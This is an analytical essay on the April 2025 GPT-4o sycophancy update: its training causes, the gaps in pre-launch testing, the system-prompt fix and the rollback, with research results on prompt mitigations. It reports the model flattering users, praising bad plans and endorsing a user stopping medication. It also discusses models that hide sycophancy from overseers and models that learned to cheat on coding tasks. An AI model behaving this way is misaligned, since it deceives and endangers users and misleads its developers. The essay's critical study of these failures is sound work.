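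Hill and Valentino-DeVries complicate his defence. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update, used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them down to a handful, and tested those on users. They chose the version that users preferred and came back to most. So retention influenced the choice between finished models, even if the people who set the rewards never thought about it. Choosing the most popular of several models is itself a mild form of training on approval. It could also favour flattery without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that participants tended to pick a sycophantic AI over neutral or challenging ones. Neither postmortem mentions return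 visits as a reward signal.

The first explanation was the system prompt. On 28 April, McLaughlin said it was to blame, and one user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns* pointed to a line in it that told GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe". Such a line could well make an already agreeable model more so. But OpenAI had also changed the weights, as Lambert noted, and it dropped the prompt explanation within days. Neither postmortem lists the prompt among the causes.

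SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Reddit users had been complaining of a "praise bias" in ChatGPT since the start of the year and found it impossible to get critical feedback. A reward signal introduced with the April update can't have caused those earlier complaints. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and a primary reward signal can hold sycophancy in check only if some already exists. The new signal therefore probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, so removing the signal would not be enough to remove the tendency.

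## Why did testing before the launch not stop it?

OpenAI's automated tests, its safety tests and a trial on real users all gave good results for the April update, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand felt that something was off, but the company launched it anyway.

### The four checks

OpenAI described its review process in the second postmortem. The table combines that description with details from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

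| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Engineers dropped low-scoring candidates, but no test covered sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Some testers found it "slightly off" | Not by itself: OpenAI launched despite the misgivings |
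| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide and health | Reportedly high scores, which OpenAI has not published | Yes |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and came back more often | Unclear, but the good result decided this launch |

Some of the offline evaluations covered personality, and OpenAI said the ones testing behaviour looked especially good. It hasn't explained how it graded them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that grading instructions for supportiveness also rewarded validation, so a personality test could have scored the update higher for flattery. Or perhaps the prompts rarely gave the model a chance to flatter anyone. OpenAI conceded only that the tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch the problem.

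The safety evaluations were the only check that OpenAI called "blocking", and most of them dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. For example, a user might ask for help building a weapon, and the model should refuse. A refusal would not have helped the users in April, who usually meant no harm and needed a reply that disagreed with them.

OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But the Reddit user who had stopped taking medication announced a decision instead of asking a question, and GPT-4o congratulated them. Without the test prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safety evaluations included messages like that.

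OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, or for risky new kinds of product, it also tests for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons and asks people to attack the model. It hasn't said whether it did either for the April update, a personality change to a model almost a year old.

OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no test of whether a new model followed it. Its research projects on related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the launch process. OpenAI said it had extensive evaluations for other parts of the Model Spec, including privacy, disallowed content and the ranking of instructions from different sources.

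Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that he found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, even though a whole section of its Model Spec dealt with sycophancy.

### The launch decision

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of a few testers' subjective impressions, even though the update had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

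The decision to launch had some justification. A handful of designers have their own tastes, and some objected mainly to a change in tone and style. Any change in a model's personality will bother somebody who liked the old one. If OpenAI had let every misgiving block an update, it might have released very few.

But the good results had little bearing on what bothered the testers, because the offline tests didn't look for flattery and flattery could improve the A/B results. An invented example shows how much this matters:

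- Suppose one update in five is seriously sycophantic.
- Suppose a sycophantic update wins its A/B test 80% of the time, because people enjoy praise, and any other update wins 70% of the time.
- Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 15% of the others.

Before any tests, a given update has a 20% chance of being sycophantic. Winning its A/B test raises that chance slightly, to about 22%. If the testers are also uneasy, the chance rises to about 53%. Good scores on tests that don't measure sycophancy don't change it.

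How unreasonable it was at the time to launch despite the testers' misgivings depends heavily on how often they had misgivings about updates that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy about 60% of harmless updates, their unease would have told OpenAI little about this one. The company hasn't said what that rate was.

OpenAI may also have had more options than it described. The April update, known internally as HH, had beaten several other candidates in the A/B test. The company could perhaps have released one of those instead, or kept the March version for a few more weeks while it worked out what the testers were reacting to. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions whether anyone suggested either option.

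The order of the checks may have mattered as well. OpenAI says it runs the A/B test after the safety checks, but doesn't say when the hands-on testing happens. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that testing, the "vibe check", after the A/B test. If that is right, the testers were judging a model that had already done better with users than the alternatives, and acting on their objections would have meant giving it up.

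### Did anyone warn about sycophancy?

OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. They report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

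These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI denied only that testers explicitly flagged sycophancy as part of hands-on testing, which might not include a conversation on Slack. A tester could have written "tone is too gushing" on a form and discussed sycophancy with colleagues on Slack. OpenAI's statement would then be accurate but would still leave readers thinking that staff had been less specific than they were.

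OpenAI was in the best position to know what its testers had reported, and it wrote its account within days. But it had a stake in how the events were presented, and nobody outside the company has checked its account.

The Times had its own sources, but the number varies for each part of its story. Four employees described the A/B result, three described the Slack channel, and one member of Model Behavior said the team had felt HH was off. Three accounts make it likely that the channel existed, but the employees were speaking months later, when everyone knew how the launch had gone, and people tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

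The article mentions the channel before the launch decision, which implies that the team created it first, but gives no date. It does not identify who made the decision or whether they had read the channel. It is also unclear whether the team or the reporters chose the word "sycophancy" to describe the channel's subject.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, from February 2026, states more bluntly that an internal team warned about the sycophancy and management overrode the team because engagement took priority. Its source is the Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

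OpenAI's internal messages could show why testing did not stop the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists of American government agencies, asked what internal documents reveal about what the company knew of the risk before 25 April, who authorised the release, and what score an update needed to pass. OpenAI has not published the answers.

Investigators may soon receive some of the records. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If the subpoena covers the channel's messages and the states make them public, they would show when the channel opened and who was in it.

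### Why a bigger A/B test would not have helped

OpenAI has said only that a small number of users took part in the A/B test. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a measure that scores a worse model higher.

Suppose that when people compare two replies side by side, 54% prefer the more flattering one. The table shows what tests of different sizes would find.

| Comparisons | Share preferring flattery, in 95 tests out of 100 | Chance that flattery wins a majority |
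|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% to 64% | about 76% |
| 1,000 | 51% to 57% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 53% to 55% | practically 100% |

The smallest test has roughly a one-in-four chance of not favouring the flattering version, and only by luck. With 10,000 comparisons, the developer would almost certainly choose the flattering version and have a very precise estimate to justify it.

A preference of this size is plausible. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective. An A/B test would record all of these choices as preferences,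 regardless of the reasons.

Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, whether they read about hypothetical situations or talked to a model themselves. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity.

OpenAI's A/B test was also weak because it measured some of the same feedback used in training. The company had added thumbs ratings to the rewards for this update, and the test measured thumbs ratings too. It also measured side-by-side preferences, and The Decoder, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between two replies. If training had taught the model to win approval without being more useful, its higher scores on these measures would have looked like an improvement.

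But people don't always like flattery, as the reaction to the update showed. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth peaked at the middle level, where the AI validated the person but kept some balance, and in most conditions it fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Why didn't OpenAI's A/B test detect this dislike?

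OpenAI may have looked at aggregate figures, which can hide a serious problem in a small share of replies. Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's replies. In nine replies out of ten, the new version is pleasantly warmer, and approval rises to 64%. In the tenth it gushes, and approval falls to 40%. Overall approval still rises to 61.6%, even though one reply in ten is much worse. Screenshots of those replies would then spread on social media. The test may also have been too short if excessive praise becomes tiresome only after a week or two, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it lasted.

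Rare harms are also difficult to test for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure counts people who seem unwell, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It also dates from six months after the update, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

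If we roughly assume, though, that 0.07% of users were especially vulnerable in April, a test on 10,000 people would include about 7 of them, and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would include about 350,000.

Seven people can't noticeably change an average taken over 10,000. They might even move it in the wrong direction, because someone in a manic episode might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls them a prophet.

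A test could detect this harm if it were large enough and counted harmful replies instead of ratings. Suppose that in a week the old version gives a harmful reply to one in ten of these vulnerable people, and the new version to two in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, OpenAI would need roughly 280,000 people in each group, which is closer to the scale of a launch than a small trial.

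A test would also have to find the harmful conversations, and in April the company wasn't yet searching for signs of distress. Events this rare would be hard for any detector to identify reliably. In a test on 10,000 people, a detector that caught nine in ten vulnerable people and wrongly flagged one in a hundred others would find about 6 real cases and 100 false ones.

OpenAI later said it does not rely on live usage alone because such conversations are rare. It also tests models before launch on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On one set of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grader scored the previous version of GPT-5 as behaving the way the company wanted 27% of the time and the new version 92%. The 92% deserves some caution because OpenAI devised the test, trained the new model towards the same goals and graded the results.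 The test could still distinguish the two versions without exposing users to either.

### Was a suitable test available?

The Times reported that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't have a test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was already working on such tests, and its main conclusion from the episode was that it had to speed up that work.

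In a brief on the update, Georgetown Law pointed out that anyone can download two sets of test questions on sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic. It concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely, citing the lack of a sycophancy test and the testers' misgivings. It also cited a Reddit comment by Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

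That part of the brief is persuasive, but its attempt to link the failure to cuts in OpenAI's safety work is less convincing. It cites the closure in 2024 of a team that studied how to control very powerful AI, and a Financial Times report from two weeks before the update that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time and money it spent on safety testing. Neither shows that anyone would have tested for flattery without the cuts. More time on the existing safety evaluations would mostly have meant more checks for misuse by malicious users.

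A public test for sycophancy might also have missed the problem, because researchers use the word for several behaviours and a model can show one without the others. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured two of them in 13 openly available models at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained model.

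Both of those are failures to stick to a correct answer, but the April update became notorious for praising bad plans. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to encourage harmful behaviour often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler wrote that OpenAI definitely should have had sycophancy tests, then asked what they would have shown. Neither the Times nor Georgetown reports what the 2022 evaluation would have shown.

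OpenAI could have written a more suitable test from its own rule. For example, it could have collected 500 bad plans, presented each as the user's own idea, and counted how often the model mentioned the main flaw. If the March version did so 70% of the time and the April update 50%, the 20-point gap would be more than six times its standard error of about 3 points. Five hundred prompts would be plenty because flattery, unlike a psychotic episode, was common. OpenAI would still have had to decide how large a drop was acceptable, and requiring a new version only to match the last one would not reduce sycophancy that was already there.

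OpenAI said that its evaluations can't catch everything and that real-world use helps it notice subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone. It added that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they did a year earlier. This defence is partly right. No developer can list every way in which hundreds of millions of people will use a chatbot, or reproduce the memories and long conversations that shape its replies. Public use did expose this fault within days.

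The defence works less well for sycophancy, because people had already identified it as a risk. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued about emotional dependence on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

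## What did the system-prompt change do, and why was it replaced within a day?

The prompt fix removed an instruction to imitate the user's manner and added one against flattery. It may well have made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but OpenAI did not report by how much in either postmortem. About a day later, OpenAI began replacing the model itself.

### The old and new instructions

OpenAI published neither version of the prompt. An X user obtained both, and Willison (2025) compared them on 29 April in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Both texts are probably genuine, because OpenAI later commented on a phrase in the old one and, as far as Willison reports, did not dispute its authenticity.

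In the old system prompt, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and preference during a conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI also wanted the conversation to feel natural and the model to show genuine curiosity.

The new text was about half as long as the old one. OpenAI asked the model to be warm but honest, then added "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Finally, it asked for professionalism and for honesty that reflected well on the company.

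The old passage contained no instruction to praise users or agree with them. The closest was the line about adapting to the user's preference, since some users prefer to hear that they are right. Matching a user's tone could also do harm indirectly, because an excited reply to an excited message about a bad plan will sound like an endorsement.

OpenAI removed the instruction to mirror the user and added the ban on flattery at the same time, so any improvement in ChatGPT's replies on Monday would not have shown which edit helped.

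The ban on flattery also covered only part of the problem. OpenAI later said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a reply can do all of that without flattery. If a user says they have stopped taking their medication, "I'm so proud of you" is arguably flattery. "You know your own body best" isn't, so only the prompt's general request for honesty would count against it.

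Neither postmortem describes any test of the new text before OpenAI gave it to everyone late on a Sunday night.

### The wrong diagnosis

On Monday McLaughlin blamed the sycophancy on the launch system message and said OpenAI had found an "antidote". Willison at first presented the old text as the prompt that had caused the sycophancy. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause, and that other people had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If they are right, the phrase can't by itself explain why ChatGPT became so much worse in the last week of April.

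It could still have made things worse in a model that was already too agreeable. To find out, OpenAI could have given the same few hundred bad plans to four combinations:

- the March weights with the old prompt
- the March weights with the new prompt
- the April weights with the old prompt
- the April weights with the new prompt

Comparing the weights from before and after the update under the old prompt would show the effect of training, and comparing the two prompts on the April weights would show the effect of the fix. Neither postmortem reports these comparisons. The essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed the system prompt as part of the update.

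An instruction can suppress a tendency that came from training, so even if the flattery eased after the edit, that would not show that the earlier prompt had caused it. McLaughlin's mistake is an easy one to make, because such an improvement would make the prompt look like the cause.

By 2 May OpenAI had traced the fault to its reward signals, which act on the model's weights. It was more explicit in August, when it wrote in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o, that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, where lower is better. These figures suggest that post-training can reduce sycophancy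 a good deal, but they don't show how much less a prompt can do, because OpenAI gave no scores for GPT-4o with and without the edited prompt.

### How far do such instructions work?

OpenAI wrote that it had changed the prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which describes its aim rather than the result. The closest thing to an assessment from the company is McLaughlin's remark, less than a day after the change, that the model should already be "slightly better". Neither Willison nor Goldman cites an outside measurement.

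The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments with other instructions, and mostly with other models. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o itself, but through OpenAI's API, which did not at first offer the April update. The paper introduced ELEPHANT, a set of measures for sycophancy in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

One of their tests used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment blamed the poster in half of the posts. The researchers asked each model for a verdict and counted how often it cleared a poster whom the top comment had blamed. They then tried six remedies, including several kinds of prompt and further training. For most models, the most effective was a sentence asking for direct advice, even if critical. For Claude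 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, none of the six improved on the original model.

The instruction made GPT-4o a somewhat better judge, but also more likely to blame people the forum had cleared. GPT-4o missed about 220 fewer of the 2,000 guilty posters and wrongly blamed about 100 more of the innocent ones. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, missed about 520 fewer and wrongly blamed about 780 more. The instruction mostly made Llama harsher without improving its judgment, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 57%.

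In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in newer models. Another language model played the user and talked to each chatbot for ten turns, pressing its case throughout. A third model then judged whether the chatbot had been sycophantic and, separately, whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings and left decisions to the user. The researchers ran 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy and 110 designed to test acknowledgement.

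Researchers gave eight models a system prompt that put accuracy first, and sycophantic failures dropped by between 24 and 57 percentage points. But failures of acknowledgement, in which a reply got the facts right but ignored the person or distorted what they had said, rose in all eight models, significantly in five. The researchers then wrote a compromise prompt that asked for proportionate warmth as well as accuracy, and tried it on four of the models. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more without making the replies colder. They had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows what careful prompt-writing can achieve on that test, and the prompt may not do as well elsewhere.

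*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, from October 2026, looked for a different downside. It gave multiple-choice questions to four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two small open models. After each question, either the user or a source described as reliable endorsed a different answer from the model's own. In half of the cases, the model's answer was wrong and the endorsed one was right, so switching was correct.

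The researchers then added system prompts warning against deferring to the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable ones. The two effects were strongly correlated, at 0.87 for the recent models and 0.90 for the small ones. (The second figure also includes a method that alters a model's internal signals.) With such a prompt, a model would be more likely to stick to an outdated dosage even if the user pasted in the corrected one from a current medicine leaflet.

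Pulipaka and colleagues saw no such stubbornness. Under both the ordinary and the accuracy-first prompt, all of their models revised their views when the user supplied good evidence. The tests differ a lot, though, and models may accept conclusive evidence in the middle of a conversation more easily than a single line claiming that an expert disagrees.

The table gives some of the results.

| Instruction and model | Sycophancy, before and after | Side effect, before and after |
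|---|---|---|
| Be direct, GPT-4o (Cheng and colleagues) | Cleared people who were in the wrong: 52% to 41% | Blamed people who weren't: 5% to 10% |
| Be direct, Llama 4 Scout (Cheng and colleagues) | 34% to 8% | 38% to 77% |
| Accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophantic conversations: 27.4% to 3.1% | Failed to acknowledge the user properly: 0.9% to 15.5% |
| Accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 64.4% to 7.4% | 5.5% to 41.8% |
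| Accuracy with warmth, Gemini 3.8 Flash (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 64.4% to 24.9% | No increase |
| Don't defer, Llama 3.1 8B (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*) | Gave in to the user: 57.4% to 21.8% | Trivia answers correct: 62.4% to 37.2% |
| Don't defer, Qwen 2.5 7B (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*) | 51.3% to 48.3% | 39.6% to 22.4% |

In the last two rows, the same words had very different effects on two models of similar size. A second, more assertive wording closed most of the gap, bringing Llama down to 43.2% and Qwen to 43.6%. So a developer can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on the next, even if both have the same name in the menu.

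Neither wording helped much when the user gave a reason for the wrong answer. Llama accepted the wrong answer 89.7% of the time without any instruction, 79.2% with one wording, and 89.5% with the other. This is discouraging because people who ask a chatbot about their plans usually give reasons.

The effect also depended on the kind of sycophancy. With the added instructions, the two small models gave less positive feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, though the sets of examples look small. Llama's average fell from about 49% to 25% or 35%, depending on the instructions' wording. Scores on three of the ELEPHANT measures, applied to open-ended requests for personal advice, barely changed. Llama went from 93.7% to 95.3% or 92.3%, and Qwen from 96.3% to 97.0% or 95.0%.

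If GPT-4o behaved like these much smaller models, the new prompt would have helped the journalist whose outline ChatGPT called "a game-changer" more than the user who had stopped taking medication, but this is only a guess. With GPT-4o itself, asking for direct advice removed about a fifth of its missed verdicts, which suggests a modest improvement and would fit McLaughlin's "slightly better". But none of the experiments used a model whose latest training had pushed it towards flattery, and such a model could respond better or worse than these did.

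### Adler's objection

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. He thought the root problem was that it is hard to give a model exactly the values its developer wants.

Strictly, this objection is about training, because a system prompt doesn't teach a model anything. But a version of it applies to prompts, since an instruction could remove the gushing language and leave the bad advice in place, without the model intending to hide it.

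Cheng and colleagues saw something like this in GPT-4o. They put instructions before each open-ended question that directly opposed one kind of sycophancy, and the scores for every kind improved significantly. But when they read the replies, they found that the model challenged users' assumptions only superficially, while people had done so in helpful ways. The researchers concluded that style is easier to correct than substance. In one of their examples, a user who has had bad falls on a longboard and has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A person answered that the fear was normal and worth listening to. GPT-4o, without such instructions, offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. An instructed model might well add a sentence about safety and then offer the same strategies.

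OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and learned of the problem largely from its users, who noticed the update because the praise was absurd. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that the fuss had arisen because GPT-4o was so bad at being a sycophant. He expected future models to be more skilful and harder to catch. If a prompt had removed the absurd praise but left the bad advice, users would have stopped posting screenshots, and OpenAI would have lost its best source of information about the problem.

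However, a good instruction seems to improve the substance of the advice as well as the tone, at least in 2026 models. In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, a language model judge identified the claim a user could act on, regardless of the tone around it, and assessed whether the advice would change without that claim. Under the accuracy-first prompt, 93% of the remaining failures were of the mildest kind, which could be fixed by repairing one clause. The judge may miss subtle cases, but it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

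Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

### Three readings of the switch

OpenAI went from the prompt fix to the rollback in about a day, and the public statements allow three explanations.

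One reading is that OpenAI meant the new prompt to solve the problem, saw on Monday that ChatGPT was still flattering people, and gave up on it. The order of events fits this reading, as does McLaughlin's talk of a "first fix" with no mention of a rollback. But no one at OpenAI has said that the new prompt failed, and the company had less than a full day to find out and no test that could have shown whether it had.

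On one reading, OpenAI had already decided to withdraw the update and changed the system prompt to limit the harm while it prepared the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company made the decision by Sunday, and OpenAI later called the new prompt a temporary workaround. This reading also makes practical sense, since OpenAI could change the prompt within hours but needed about a day to replace the model.

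The evidence that OpenAI had already decided on the rollback when it changed the prompt is weaker than it looks, though. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that it had taken "immediate action" by changing the prompt on Sunday night and starting the rollback on Monday, but it didn't say whether it had decided on the rollback by the time it changed the prompt. The Times reported that it had, but did so seven months later and didn't say who had supplied that detail. Altman's promise of fixes that Sunday could have meant either step.

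**The diagnosis changed.** On this reading, OpenAI blamed the prompt on Sunday, found on Monday that the fault was in the weights, and changed its remedy to match. The diagnosis did change. McLaughlin blamed the system message on Monday, and by Tuesday OpenAI was blaming its use of short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the search for the cause in Monday's war room, which would have left time for it to influence the rollback that began that night. But they also report that the decision to revert came before the war room met, and OpenAI didn't need to know what was wrong with the update to withdraw it.

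The second reading is the best supported, though not by a wide margin. The truth is probably a mixture, in which whoever decided to revert had done so by Sunday or early Monday, while the people working on the prompt believed they had found the cause and said so in public. A dated internal message ordering the rollback would settle the question.

If OpenAI meant the prompt change only to buy time, the April 2025 rollback doesn't show that the change failed, because OpenAI didn't wait to see how well it worked.

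### Documented and inferred reasons

The only reason OpenAI gave for acting was that by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as the company expected. It has never explained why it rolled the model back instead of improving the prompt. The obvious explanations are mostly inferences from the circumstances at the time.

| Possible reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The fault lay in the weights | OpenAI blamed its training from 29 April | That it knew this when it chose to revert |
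| OpenAI couldn't confirm that a patch had worked | It had no launch test for sycophancy | That this made it distrust the patch |
| An earlier version was available | The March version had served users until 24 April | That this made reverting more attractive than repairing |
| The harm was serious | On 2 May OpenAI listed mental health, over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns | That these concerns decided the matter over the weekend |
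| The publicity was bad | Users complained from the first day, and the Times called the episode embarrassing | That embarrassment hastened the rollback |

The second and third reasons together seem the most persuasive. If OpenAI had kept the April weights, it would have had to judge the patched model by staff impressions and whatever users posted next. Staff impressions had been right about this update, but they had not been precise enough for anyone to act on. Hundreds of millions of people had used the March version for four weeks, so OpenAI knew roughly what to expect from it, though this did not prove it was free of sycophancy.

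The first reason is a weaker explanation of what happened, because the decision may have come before the diagnosis, but it is still a good argument for reverting. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that once training has rewarded a behaviour enough, the model may develop a general drive towards it that is very hard to remove or counterbalance. For models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it concludes that a developer probably has to go back to a version saved before the model learned to cheat. It offers no experiment in support, and the results for accuracy-first prompts suggest that developers can largely counterbalance sycophancy. But they would have to know how well the counterbalance was working, and OpenAI did not know this in April.

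OpenAI also treated the prompt change and the rollback as complementary. Its first postmortem listed better system prompts among its next steps, alongside changes to training. OpenAI later said it had both rolled back the update and adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production". This may be why Goldman, writing on 1 May, described the new prompt as the one in use after the rollback, although Willison had posted it before the rollback was complete.

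### Why the rollback took a day

OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, but it hasn't described the steps. In general, a model that serves hundreds of millions of people runs as separate copies on many servers, and in a rollback each copy has to load the old weights before it can answer anyone. If OpenAI had switched every server at once, ChatGPT would have stopped working until the servers were ready.

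Suppose 100 groups of servers were running the April update and OpenAI could take four out of service at a time. If each group took an hour to load the old weights and pass its checks, the rollback would take 25 hours. Taking eight out at a time would halve that, but leave less capacity to handle a busy period or a fault in the restored version.

A gradual switch also lets engineers stop if something breaks. OpenAI may have had extra reason to be careful, because the memory feature and other parts of ChatGPT had kept changing, and an older model might not have worked smoothly with all of them. This is speculation, but it fits the company's remark about avoiding new issues.

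Paying subscribers came last, and until their turn came the edited prompt was the only protection they had.

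## Did returning to the earlier version remove the problem?

The rollback removed the April update and whatever flattery it had added. But OpenAI probably restored a version that Altman had also called "too sycophant-y". Tests later in 2025 found that GPT-4o still flattered users and encouraged delusions, much more than its successor did. None of those tests included the April update, so they can't show how much the rollback helped.

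### Which version came back

Neither postmortem names the restored version. In the first, OpenAI describes it only as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the March version, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the November 2024 model. The March version is much more plausible because OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice between the two.

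The Times also reports that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further, but the article doesn't say who supplied this detail. The Batch may have assumed that ChatGPT had been using the most recent GPT-4o with a date in its name.

The difference matters because Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The November model came before both the January and March updates, so restoring it would have undone every update he could have meant. Restoring the March version undid only the April update. Altman didn't name the updates, but "the last couple" most naturally means March and April, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the "sycophant-y" versions.

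OpenAI could therefore truthfully call the restored model "more balanced" than the withdrawn one even if it was still too agreeable. Suppose the November version praised 20 bad plans in 100, the March version 35 and the April update 60. Going back to March would still leave the rate 15 points higher than in November. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures. If the Times is right, the company chose to keep some of the flattery to keep the improvements in maths, science and coding.

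### Was the March version healthy?

Jeong (2026) takes the opposite view, writing that GPT-4o "was not pathologically sycophantic" before the update and that the update introduced the condition. The paper, *M-CARE*, proposes describing AI models' faults in the format of medical case reports, and the April update is one of its 20 cases.

The evidence that the rollback removed the problem is thin. Jeong relies on OpenAI's public statements, and the case includes no test of either version. Jeong grades the evidence at level 2 of 4, defined in the paper as structured observation with partial controls. A company's statements about its own product seem closer to level 1, which includes unverified reports from third parties. Jeong also doesn't say how sycophantic a model has to be to count as pathological.

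In the same paper, Jeong attributes the episode to "successive" rounds of training that amplified sycophancy. If earlier rounds contributed, the model was presumably already somewhat sycophantic before the last round.

Other evidence also suggests that the problem predated the April update. Reddit users had complained of ChatGPT's "praise bias" since the start of 2025, and OpenAI's leaders received a surge of strange emails in March.

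Jeong might still be right in a narrower sense. The March version's flattery was probably milder or easier to overlook, since hundreds of millions of people used it for four weeks without anything like the outcry of late April. But an outcry is a poor measure of flattery. The people who emailed Altman in March weren't complaining about ChatGPT, which they thought understood them better than any person ever had.

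### Tests after the rollback

In the first check, Anna Stewart of CNN asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It offered to explore the question "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense" before it said no, while Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered, "Nah, you're not a god". One question is weak evidence, and on 8 May Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, was still asking whether ChatGPT had been fixed.

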